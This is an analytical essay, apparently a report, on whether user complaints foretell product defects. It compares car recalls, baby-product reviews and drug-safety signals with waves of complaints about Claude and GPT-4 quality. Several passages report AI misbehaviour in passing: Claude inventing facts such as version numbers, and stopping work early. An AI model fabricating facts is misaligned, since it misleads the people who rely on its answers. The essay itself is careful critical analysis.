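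Shi and colleagues also applied the program to well-known recalls, including five GM cases that they link to the ignition switch. A year ahead, it gave each of the five a recall probability of at least 0.69, far above its alarm threshold, which was below 0.30. They conclude that it would have recommended these recalls a year early. But the estimates hardly changed as the recalls approached. The estimate for the 2010 Chevrolet HHR was 0.824 two years ahead and 0.826 three months ahead. If new complaints had driven the estimates, we would expect them to rise. The program may instead have learned which kinds of car tend to be recalled.

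### Learning from the future

Shi and colleagues divided their cars between training and test data at random, so their program could have learned from events that happened after the date of the forecast. Jones and colleagues are sceptical of high accuracy in recall prediction because many studies split their data at random, which can cause this problem. They wrote to the researchers behind such studies and got no reply. They do not single out Shi and colleagues' paper, but their objection applies to it.

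Suppose cars A and B contain the same faulty switch, and their manufacturer recalls them in 2014 in two separate campaigns. A random split puts A in the training data and B in the test data. From A's complaints and its recall, the program learns that the words "key" and "knee" tend to precede a recall. It then predicts B's recall from complaints that arrived before 2013. Nobody could have used the program to get this year of warning in 2013, because it learned which words to look for from a recall in 2014. A fair test would train the program only on records that existed at the end of 2012 and score its forecasts for later years.

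As a precaution, Shi and colleagues kept all the cars named in the same recall notice in the same part of the data. This does not help when a manufacturer issues several recalls for the same fault, as GM did for its ignition switches.

The program can also learn from events after the prediction date without using complaints, because its inputs include each car's brand and model year. In 2018 Mazda recalled the 2005 MPV because its air bag inflators could explode after long exposure to humidity and changing temperatures. Owners could not have noticed this fault in normal driving. If the training data contain similar recalls of other cars from model years around 2005, the program can learn that cars from those years are likely to be recalled. It would then predict the MPV recall correctly whatever the owners had written.

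We can't tell how much this inflates the results unless someone repeats the study in time order. The version without complaint text also uses the brand and model year, so it has the same advantage. The improvement from using the complaint text is therefore more believable than the accuracy figures, although the topics and weights also come partly from later recalls.

### Owners' forums

Owners also discuss faults with one another on car forums. Abrahams and colleagues studied these posts and popularised the use of "smoke words", which are words that suggest a defect or danger. Their programs identified vehicle defects with 62–77% accuracy, according to *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (Bhat and Culotta, 2017). Accuracy counts both correct alarms and correct non-alarms, so it does not tell us the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are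 correct. According to Jones and colleagues, later work in this line found sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is, to be of limited use. That makes sense, because an owner can be just as angry about a repair bill as about failing brakes.

A post about a defect may not lead to a recall. Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues (2018) report in *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products* that another study compared posts with recalls, and predicted half of Toyota's recalls from the ToyotaNation forum. They do not say how many false alarms this involved.

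The choice of forum also matters. Jones and colleagues searched two general repair forums, which added almost nothing to their results. They attribute this to the small number of posts, 24,672 in all, and to the forums' appeal to enthusiasts. They are now collecting posts from about 40 forums devoted to particular manufacturers.

### Reviews of baby products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of types of household products. In the 2015 fiscal year, it received 85,000 calls to its hotline and 2,539 reports through its website, SaferProducts.gov, and completed 410 recalls in cooperation with manufacturers. Parents also describe accidents in Amazon reviews, but the agency has only a small team that searches the internet for such accounts by hand.

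Bhat and Culotta built a program to find these reviews. Training one would normally require people to label thousands of reviews as hazardous or harmless. Bhat and Culotta instead used 2,010 complaints about children's products from the CPSC's website as examples of hazards, and 20,000 random five-star reviews from Amazon's baby category as examples of harmless reviews. A few of the five-star reviews might mention a hazard, but too few to affect the training much.

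The first version of the program mistakenly treated words such as "pampers" and "crib" as signs of danger, because nappies and cots were more common in the complaints than in the reviews. In the training data, 91% of the texts that contained "pampers" were complaints. Bhat and Culotta ran this version on all 915,446 reviews in the category. It flagged only 2% of the reviews containing "pampers", but 29% of those containing "very dangerous". They retrained the program, using these percentages to give phrases like "very dangerous" more influence than product names.

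Testing the program did require labels, so the researchers read 448 reviews, 97 of which described a hazard. The final version found 83% of the hazardous reviews, and 86% of its flags were correct. The first version had found 78%, and 73% of its flags were correct. Some of the remaining false alarms were reviews that praised a product by describing the dangers of a competitor's.

The 86% is the chance that a flagged review describes a hazard, not that a recall will follow. In the sample used to calculate it, 22% of reviews described hazards, partly because the researchers had searched for words such as "hurt" and "dangerous". Hazards are much rarer among ordinary reviews, so a flagged review there may be less likely to describe one.

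Bhat and Culotta also ran the program on reviews of 86 recalled products. For 45% of them, it flagged at least one review from before the recall. For example, in December 2010 a parent wrote that the front of a Contours stroller had collapsed because two pins had popped out. The manufacturer recalled the stroller 592 days later because the front wheel assembly could break. Another example appeared 121 days before the official recall of a different stroller, but the reviewer already knew that the distributor was recalling it.

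The paper does not give the share of never-recalled products that had at least one flagged review, but we can estimate it roughly. The program flagged 1.2% of all reviews of these products. If the flags fell at random, a product with 50 reviews would have a 45% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45). The recalled products had 85 reviews each on average, including those from after the recall. One flagged review before a recall is therefore weak evidence that the program detected the defect.

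The rate of flags is a better measure. The program flagged 2.8% of the reviews of recalled products, 2.3 times the rate for other products. But that figure includes reviews from after the recall, and "recalled" was one of the words the program had learned to use in flagging reviews. Average star ratings would have been even less useful to an investigator. Recalled products averaged 3.8 stars and the others 4.1. Most parents would still be satisfied with a product whose defect injured one child in a thousand, and nearly half of the reviews of recalled products gave five stars.

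Reviews are more numerous than complaints and are published sooner. The program flagged 2,840 reviews from 2013, while the CPSC's website received 432 complaints about the same category of products that year. Amazon publishes a review immediately, but the median complaint took 30 days to appear on the CPSC's site.

Bleaney and colleagues asked investigators what share of flagged reviews could be false alarms. One at the CPSC said no more than half, while a former Health Canada investigator would have accepted nine in ten. The researchers then labelled 3,773 Amazon reviews of baby products, 424 of which mentioned a safety issue, and added complaints and recall notices from the United States and Europe. They trained six programs on this material, ran them on 100,000 new reviews, and read the 50 reviews each program ranked as most dangerous.

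The best program was right about 33 of its 50 reviews (66%), much better than choosing one-star reviews at random, since only 16% of those mentioned a safety issue. It was also more accurate than the smoke words used in an earlier study of toy reviews, which were right about 39% of the top 400.

The same program did worse when it had to classify every labelled review. It found 71% of the safety issues, but only 34% of its flags were correct. An agency that reads only the highest-ranked reviews wastes less time, but does not learn how many hazards it missed in the rest.

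Neither study gives a typical lead time, which may be short for a dramatic fault. In an example from Bleaney and colleagues, customers were reporting by 24 August 2016 that Samsung's Galaxy Note7 caught fire, and the recall came 22 days later.

### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators have analysed reports statistically for much longer. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators rarely know how many people took a drug or how many side effects went unreported. Disproportionality analysis, which needs neither number, compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. The complaint indicator that Jones and colleagues tested on GM's cars makes a similar comparison.

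Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Reports of liver damage | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Suppose liver damage makes up 20 of 400 reports about drug X (5%) and 500 of 50,000 reports about other drugs (1%). The proportional reporting ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. One common rule flags a drug and reaction for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test suggests that the difference is not due to chance.

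When few reports are expected, the ratio of observed to expected reports can be large by accident. If we expect 0.1 reports by chance and one arrives, the ratio is 10. The information component, another standard measure, therefore adds 0.5 to both numbers before dividing them and taking the logarithm. This reduces the ratio from 10 to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. The ratio would barely change if we expected 10 reports and received 100.

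Regulators use this ratio to decide which cases to read, and then look for other evidence that the drug is responsible. A ratio of 5 does not mean that drug X makes liver damage five times as likely. News about liver damage could prompt doctors to report it more often. The ratio would also double if reports of the drug's other reactions fell from 380 to 180, even if no more patients had liver damage.

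The European research project WEB-RADR tested whether such statistics also work on social media. Caster and colleagues (2018) collected 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015, and used software to identify the drugs and reactions mentioned in them. They checked the results against 200 validated safety signals, which are links between a drug and a reaction that earlier reviews had supported. For comparison, they applied the same statistics to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side effect reports.

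The posts did no better than guessing. Their AUC was between 47% and 53%, depending on the statistic, compared with 64% to 69% for VigiBase. At best, the posts raised an alarm before the date of the known signal in 31 of the 200 cases (16%), while VigiBase did so in 66 (33%).

Part of the problem may have been the software, which had to recognise drugs and symptoms in informal language, and today's language models might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about user reports on AI models, since users mostly complain in posts rather than through a reporting system.

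### The studies compared

Only Shi and colleagues report both a sensitivity and a false alarm rate measured against actual recalls. Their random split probably makes both rates look better than they would be in practice. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Study | Source of reports | Standard of truth | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Complaints to NHTSA | GM ignition switch recalls | – | – | 7.4 years on average, about what chance would give |
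| Shi and colleagues | Complaints to NHTSA | First recall of a model and model year | 74% | 94%, where 75% of cases had a recall | AUC of 80% a year ahead |
| Bhat and Culotta, test on labelled reviews | Amazon reviews | Researchers' judgement that a review describes a hazard | 83% | 86% | – |
| Bhat and Culotta, test on recalled products | Amazon reviews | CPSC recalls | 45% of products had a flagged review before the recall | – | 117 to 592 days in five chosen examples |
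| Bleaney and colleagues | Amazon reviews | Researchers' judgement that a review mentions a safety issue | 71% of labelled reviews | 34% of all flags; 66% of the top 50 | – |
| WEB-RADR, social media | Twitter and Facebook posts | 200 validated drug safety signals | 16% before the signal's date | – | – |
| WEB-RADR, VigiBase | Side effect reports | The same 200 signals | 33% before the signal's date | – | – |

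## AI complaints that developers later confirmed

AI companies do not announce recalls, so researchers cannot check complaints about models against a list of recalls. The closest substitute is the few cases in which a developer investigated a wave of complaints and published the cause. Anthropic has done this in detail twice, for declines in Claude's quality in August and September 2025 and in March and April 2026. These cases are well documented because Anthropic confirmed them, so they can show what users get right and wrong during a real decline, but not how often a wave of complaints reflects a real decline.

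### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Some users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). At first the company could not tell these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the serving system.

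The earliest error began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, the mid-sized model, went to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

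The routing was also "sticky", so users whose requests had gone to a wrong server tended to keep getting worse answers. Some people therefore had a long run of poor answers while most had none. Two forum users could disagree about whether Claude had collapsed and both be truthfully describing their own experience.

On 25 August a second fault appeared on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic uses alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one of the likely ones. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The software news site InfoQ (2025) dates the fault to 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the largest models,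 and 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault began at almost the same time and affected the same step. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A code change triggered a dormant bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, and the bug sometimes made the method return the wrong tokens. Haiku 3.5, the smallest model, had this fault for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, it also affected Opus 3 and some requests to Sonnet 4.

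Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. Anthropic said this created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company as saying this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test that scores only the finished program counts a success, even though the user waited longer and read a confusing answer.

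Another possible reason is that sending some questions to the wrong server may lower an evaluation score by less than chance variation does. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and Claude normally answers 80% of them correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and Claude fails all of them, the score drops by about 0.6 points. If 16% go to the wrong server and accuracy on those falls by five points, the score drops by only 0.8 points.

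Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers could read a complaint on Reddit that something had gone wrong in a conversation, but they could not easily look at the conversation itself.

Anthropic confirmed two of the faults on 9 September and said on 12 September that it had found the causes of all the reported problems. It published the full account on 17 September. It had also acknowledged an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status*. This was probably the corrupted output of 25 to 28 August, since the models and duration match.

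### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The faults of 2026 were in the software built around the models, which had not themselves changed. They affected Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands, and two related products. Programmers who used the models through the API were unaffected.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with its reasoning effort set to "high". This setting affects how much reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Some users complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" and told users so in a dialog box.

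Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at medium. The company restored the higher default on 7 April and later called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but Anthropic had judged the loss worth the gain in speed.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The servers also keep recently processed text in a cache, but they clear it after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session means processing the text again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

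Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic writes that Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing so. Users saw this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Because each deletion changed the conversation, the text no longer matched the cache and the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

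The third change accompanied Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because that model tends to write at length, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

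The evidence for this third fault is the weakest. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks in the evaluation or a margin of error, and a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a 3% drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because two models showed the same drop.

### Why the decline looked vague

From 26 March to 7 April the lower default and the deletion bug were both active, but they affected different people. Someone who had set effort back to high and often returned to old sessions would have seen the model forget things. Someone who started a new session each morning at the default effort would have seen hastier work but no memory loss. API users would have seen neither problem. The two problems ended on different dates, and the word limit came with a new model six days after the second fix.

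These reports showed little agreement on what was wrong or when it had started. Anthropic began looking into them in early March, but again found them hard to separate from the usual variation in feedback.

Staff who used Claude Code every day did not reproduce the problems at first either. Many used a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

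Sessions left idle for over an hour are common for some users, though Anthropic calls them a "corner case", meaning an unusual combination of conditions. In April 2026, Willison counted 11 such sessions open on his computer, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. An evaluation that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger the bug that a user with his habits would encounter every day.

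Anthropic credits the eventual diagnosis to users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April she filed a report titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. It drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), though Vanik (2026) explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*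 that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from his records.

The records covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. The analysis counted what Claude did before it changed a file and how often the user had to step in, rather than relying on anyone's impression of quality.

| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
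| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis concluded that Anthropic had reduced Claude's reasoning, which had made Claude edit before investigating. It also linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The update affected 1.5% of the reasoning passages in the logs on 5 March and all of them by 12 March. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to the load on its servers.

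Anthropic's later account supports part of this. The company did lower the default effort in early March, and interruptions tripled between the second and third periods. In the last days of the data, after the deletion bug appeared, interruptions nearly doubled again to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, and visible self-corrections rose to 26.6. We would expect both increases from a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning.

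But most of the fall in reading happened too early for any of the confirmed faults to have caused it. Claude was already reading only 3.2 files per edit in the last week of February. The analysis also estimated the length of Claude's reasoning from a coded signature attached to each passage of reasoning, which closely tracked the true length where both were available. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, then changed less, at 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

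Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in early April that the update hid the reasoning on the screen but did not reduce it. He suggested that the missing text had distorted the analysis. The missing text cannot explain the February drop, because the logs contained all the reasoning text until 4 March. The lower default cannot explain it either, because it came in March. His remaining explanation was adaptive thinking, a feature that arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. The decline in February may therefore have been a real difference between two models, though Vanik disagreed with Anthropic that it was an improvement.

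Vanik's working habits had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, against about 15,000 in the third, so a few unusual tasks could have shifted the early figures considerably. Files read per edit had also fallen from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, when nobody was complaining.

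Some of the most striking numbers in the analysis are unreliable:

- A script that blocked phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it could not have fired earlier.
- The number of requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold from February to March, while the number of prompts stayed the same. But the February records contain 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests. Nearly every prompt needs at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing.
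- The gap between the hours with the most and the least reasoning grew from a ratio of 2.6 to 8.8, which the analysis took as a sign of rationing. The larger ratio depends on 13 passages written at one in the morning. Without that hour and another with only 50 passages, the ratio is 2.6 again.

The counts of reading and interruptions do not have these particular flaws and are the better evidence that Vanik's sessions had become worse, but little of the case for rationing remains.

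Another exchange with Cherny pointed to a problem that is not among the three confirmed faults. A user sent him five transcripts in which Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. Cherny found that the user's effort setting was high throughout, but Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up. Its answers after long reasoning were correct. He said adaptive thinking seemed to be giving too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who sent the transcripts still got poor results. Anthropic's account of 23 April does not mention the problem, so the defect remains plausible but unconfirmed.

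### How much warning the complaints gave

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the date of the first complaint about each fault, but we can still put an upper limit on the lead time because nobody can report a fault before it exists.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Public confirmation | Longest possible lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 September | 35 days |
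| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 17 September | 23 days |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 9 September | 14 days |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 23 April | 50 days |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 23 April | 28 days |
| Word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 23 April | 7 days |

The 2025 fix dates are for the first repairs, and some systems were not fixed until 18 September. The lead time for corrupted output was shorter for Opus users if the 56.5-hour fault was the one that corrupted their output.

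The session analysis cites one independent report of a decline under the lower default, dated 8 March. That was 30 days before Anthropic reversed the change and 46 days before it published its account. The company had disclosed the change from the start, and according to Axios, Cherny was already telling users on 6 March how to raise the setting. Anthropic took longer to accept that the new default was a mistake.

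These lead times are short compared with the years that passed before the General Motors recall, but software companies can undo a change in hours. An investigation in the first week might have stopped requests from going to the wrong servers before 29 August, when the error became far more common. But the error at first affected fewer than one in a hundred Sonnet 4 requests, and the early complaints may have looked much like those of any other week.

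A report of Thai characters in an English answer would have been far more useful than a report that Claude seemed dull. A model that is working properly almost never mixes alphabets this way, so such a report is very strong evidence of a fault. Complaints that a model is dull are weaker evidence because people make them every week, even when nothing is wrong.

### Scoring the users

Users did much better on symptoms and trends than on causes.

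| Claim | 2025 wave | 2026 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Largely right: worse answers, stray characters, broken code | Largely right: forgetfulness, repetition, odd use of tools, limits that ran out early |
| Trend | Right for the users affected | Right from 4 March; the decline that some users dated to February has no confirmed fault behind it |
| Cause | Deliberate downgrading: not supported | Deliberate downgrading, a cheaper model or saving computing power: not supported as users described them |

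These scores apply to users as a group. Anthropic did not say what share of complaining users had encountered one of the faults. In 2025 most Sonnet 4 requests reached the right servers even in the worst hour, so some complaints probably came from people whose service had not changed. In the Toyota case, too, real defects explained only some of the complaints.

Complaints continued at times when none of the three confirmed faults was active, such as between 10 and 16 April 2026. On 14 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described users who were still angry. One was a research manager at Microsoft who had found Claude "extremely sloppy" over the previous two weeks. The lower default effort could not have affected him because he had set effort to the maximum, but the deletion bug could have affected him for part of that time. After Anthropic had announced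 all the fixes, another user called Claude Code barely usable "in the past couple of days". These users may have encountered an undiscovered fault or started to notice mistakes they would once have overlooked.

Outside measurements give little indication of how large the decline was. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is hard to interpret without the method and the raw numbers. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These results are nearly identical and compare different models, so they aren't evidence that Claude Code became worse in March.

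Many users believed Claude had become worse because Anthropic was short of computing power and had secretly weakened the model to use less. They were close to the truth about the shortage. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, and it had tightened usage limits at peak hours. But the company denied that this was why Claude had become worse, and it has said after both waves of complaints that it never deliberately degrades its models.

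The denial is narrower than it may sound. All three changes in 2026 were meant to make Claude respond faster or process less text, and Anthropic chose the lower default knowing that its own tests showed slightly worse results. Users who said that Anthropic had traded quality for efficiency were right about the lower default, but those who said it had swapped in a cheaper model were wrong, if the company's account is accurate. In 2025, a routing mistake did cause some users to get answers from different servers.

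All these findings about causes come from Anthropic, which had paying customers to keep and, according to press reports, a stock market listing to prepare. Outsiders can check parts of its accounts, such as the effort setting and the dates of software updates, but not why managers approved a change or how the company divided its computing power. The accounts admit embarrassing mistakes, which makes them more credible than a bare denial, but they could still leave out a motive.

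Anthropic's first explanation in 2026 was also incomplete. When Cherny answered Laurenzo in early April, he discussed the hidden reasoning and the two settings changes, but not the bug that was then deleting Claude's reasoning in resumed sessions. Users had described the bug's symptoms before Anthropic publicly identified the cause.

### A hidden limit that Anthropic did intend

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But when a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, users saw a message that a less powerful model would answer.

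Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. The company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Critics learned of the limit from the document rather than from noticing worse answers, so user reports did not uncover it. It affected about three requests in 10,000, which made a wave of complaints about the answers themselves unlikely. A user who got a weakened answer and suspected sabotage might have had trouble convincing anyone, particularly because Anthropic had written less than seven weeks earlier that it never intentionally degraded its models.

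The episode makes suspicions of deliberate downgrading somewhat more plausible than they were in April, and gives reason to put less weight on a developer's general denial. It does not support the theory that Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power, because the company's stated purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development by others, and the limit covered too few requests to save much.

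## AI complaints that were not confirmed

Nobody has published a cause for four earlier waves of complaints, two about GPT-4 in 2023 and two about Claude in April and August 2024. Some may have been false alarms. In others, the developer may have missed a defect, or found one and said nothing. On 11 April 2026, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's decline (VentureBeat, 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic published its account of three faults.

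### GPT-4 in mid-2023

By late May 2023, users on Reddit and Hacker News were complaining that GPT-4 had become worse. Some noted that the GPT-4 logo in ChatGPT had turned from black to purple and that text sometimes appeared faster, which they took to mean that OpenAI was using less computation. The Decoder (2023) reported these observations along with a reply from Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with OpenAI's outside developers. He said that the model behind the API had not changed since mid-March, but that the version in ChatGPT was "always changing".

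His assurance therefore did not cover the product that many of the complaints were about. Willison (2023) noticed this at the time and suspected that ChatGPT got new models much more often than the API did.

In July 2023 Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied that GPT-4 had become "dumber" and said each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesised that people who use a model more heavily notice flaws they had missed before. The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023) reports that he also asked for examples and blamed a bug for one in which GPT-4 gave the right answer only on the second attempt.

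Outsiders could check part of this because OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4 from March and June through the API. But they could not go back to ChatGPT as it was in April and compare it with ChatGPT in May.

### The prime number test

Within a week of Welinder's denial, a study seemed to prove the users right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on several tasks. In one, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

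Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Random guessing between the two would have scored about 50%, so a model that scored 2.4% must have given the same answer to nearly every question.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested composite numbers that were each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30, so the last digit did not reveal that they were composite. The March version called nearly all of these prime too, often after listing the primes it needed to divide by without doing the divisions.

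Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their paper on 1 August in response, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which the critique appeared. The new version added 500 composite numbers:

| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 488 (97.6%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| 500 composites | 352 (70.4%) | 499 (99.8%) |
| All 1,000 numbers | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The fall in accuracy shrank from 95 percentage points to 33. The June score of 51.1% is almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "composite". But the March score of 84% is well above guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that both versions were equally bad.

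The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A program that called these composite and everything else prime would get 67% of the composites and all of the primes right, or about 84% overall, which is what the March version scored. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy composites, so the same program would have got all of theirs wrong. This is only a plausible account, because the totals do not show which composites the March version got right. Its answer that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 is consistent with the account, since 4,323 is 3 × 1,441.

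Adding an instruction to think step by step raised accuracy by 24.4 points for the March version and 0.1 points for the June version, probably because the June version did not follow the instruction. The June version's answers averaged four characters, the length of "[No]", compared with 638 for the March version.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou found the same pattern with questions about how many happy numbers there are in a short interval. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by adding up the squares of its digits and repeating this with each result. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

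| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Not asked | 27.0% | 32.0% |

About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a program that always answered "one" would have scored about 33%. The June version gave that answer most of the time. Without the instruction to "think step by step", neither version beat that score. With it, the March version wrote out its work, but the June version usually didn't. This was a change in behaviour, but it was a large loss for anyone who relied on the instruction.

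The coding test was also misleading, because it penalised formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that an automatic checker accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but make the checker reject the program. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed. The code had improved, although the model no longer followed the instruction to write only code.

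Blind votes offer another check. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the March version a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. In this system the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference d between their ratings:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 49 points means that voters would prefer the March version about 57% of the time. LMSYS, which ran the site, warned that its voters might have changed since the summer, or that the comparison might be unfair because the March version had never been compared with the newer models, so it brought the March version back to collect more votes. A later table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* gives ratings of 1185 for the March version and 1158 for the June version, which means voters would prefer the March version about 54% of the time. By then each version had more than 33,000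 votes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Voters did like the June version slightly less, but the difference was much smaller than the prime number test suggested.

This evidence does not show whether the users who complained in May were right. According to LMSYS, the API switched to the June version on 27 June, weeks after the complaints began, so we can learn little about what ChatGPT was running in May by comparing the two API versions.

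### "Lazy" GPT-4 in late 2023

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", had not updated the model since 11 November, and was looking into a fix.

OpenAI's statement is compatible with a real decline. If the update of 11 November made the model lazier than it had been in October, users were right that it had got worse, even though it did not change afterwards. OpenAI added that differences in behaviour can be subtle and may affect only some prompts, according to Search Engine Roundtable. CIO Dive reported that the company also said training runs on identical data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and writing styles.

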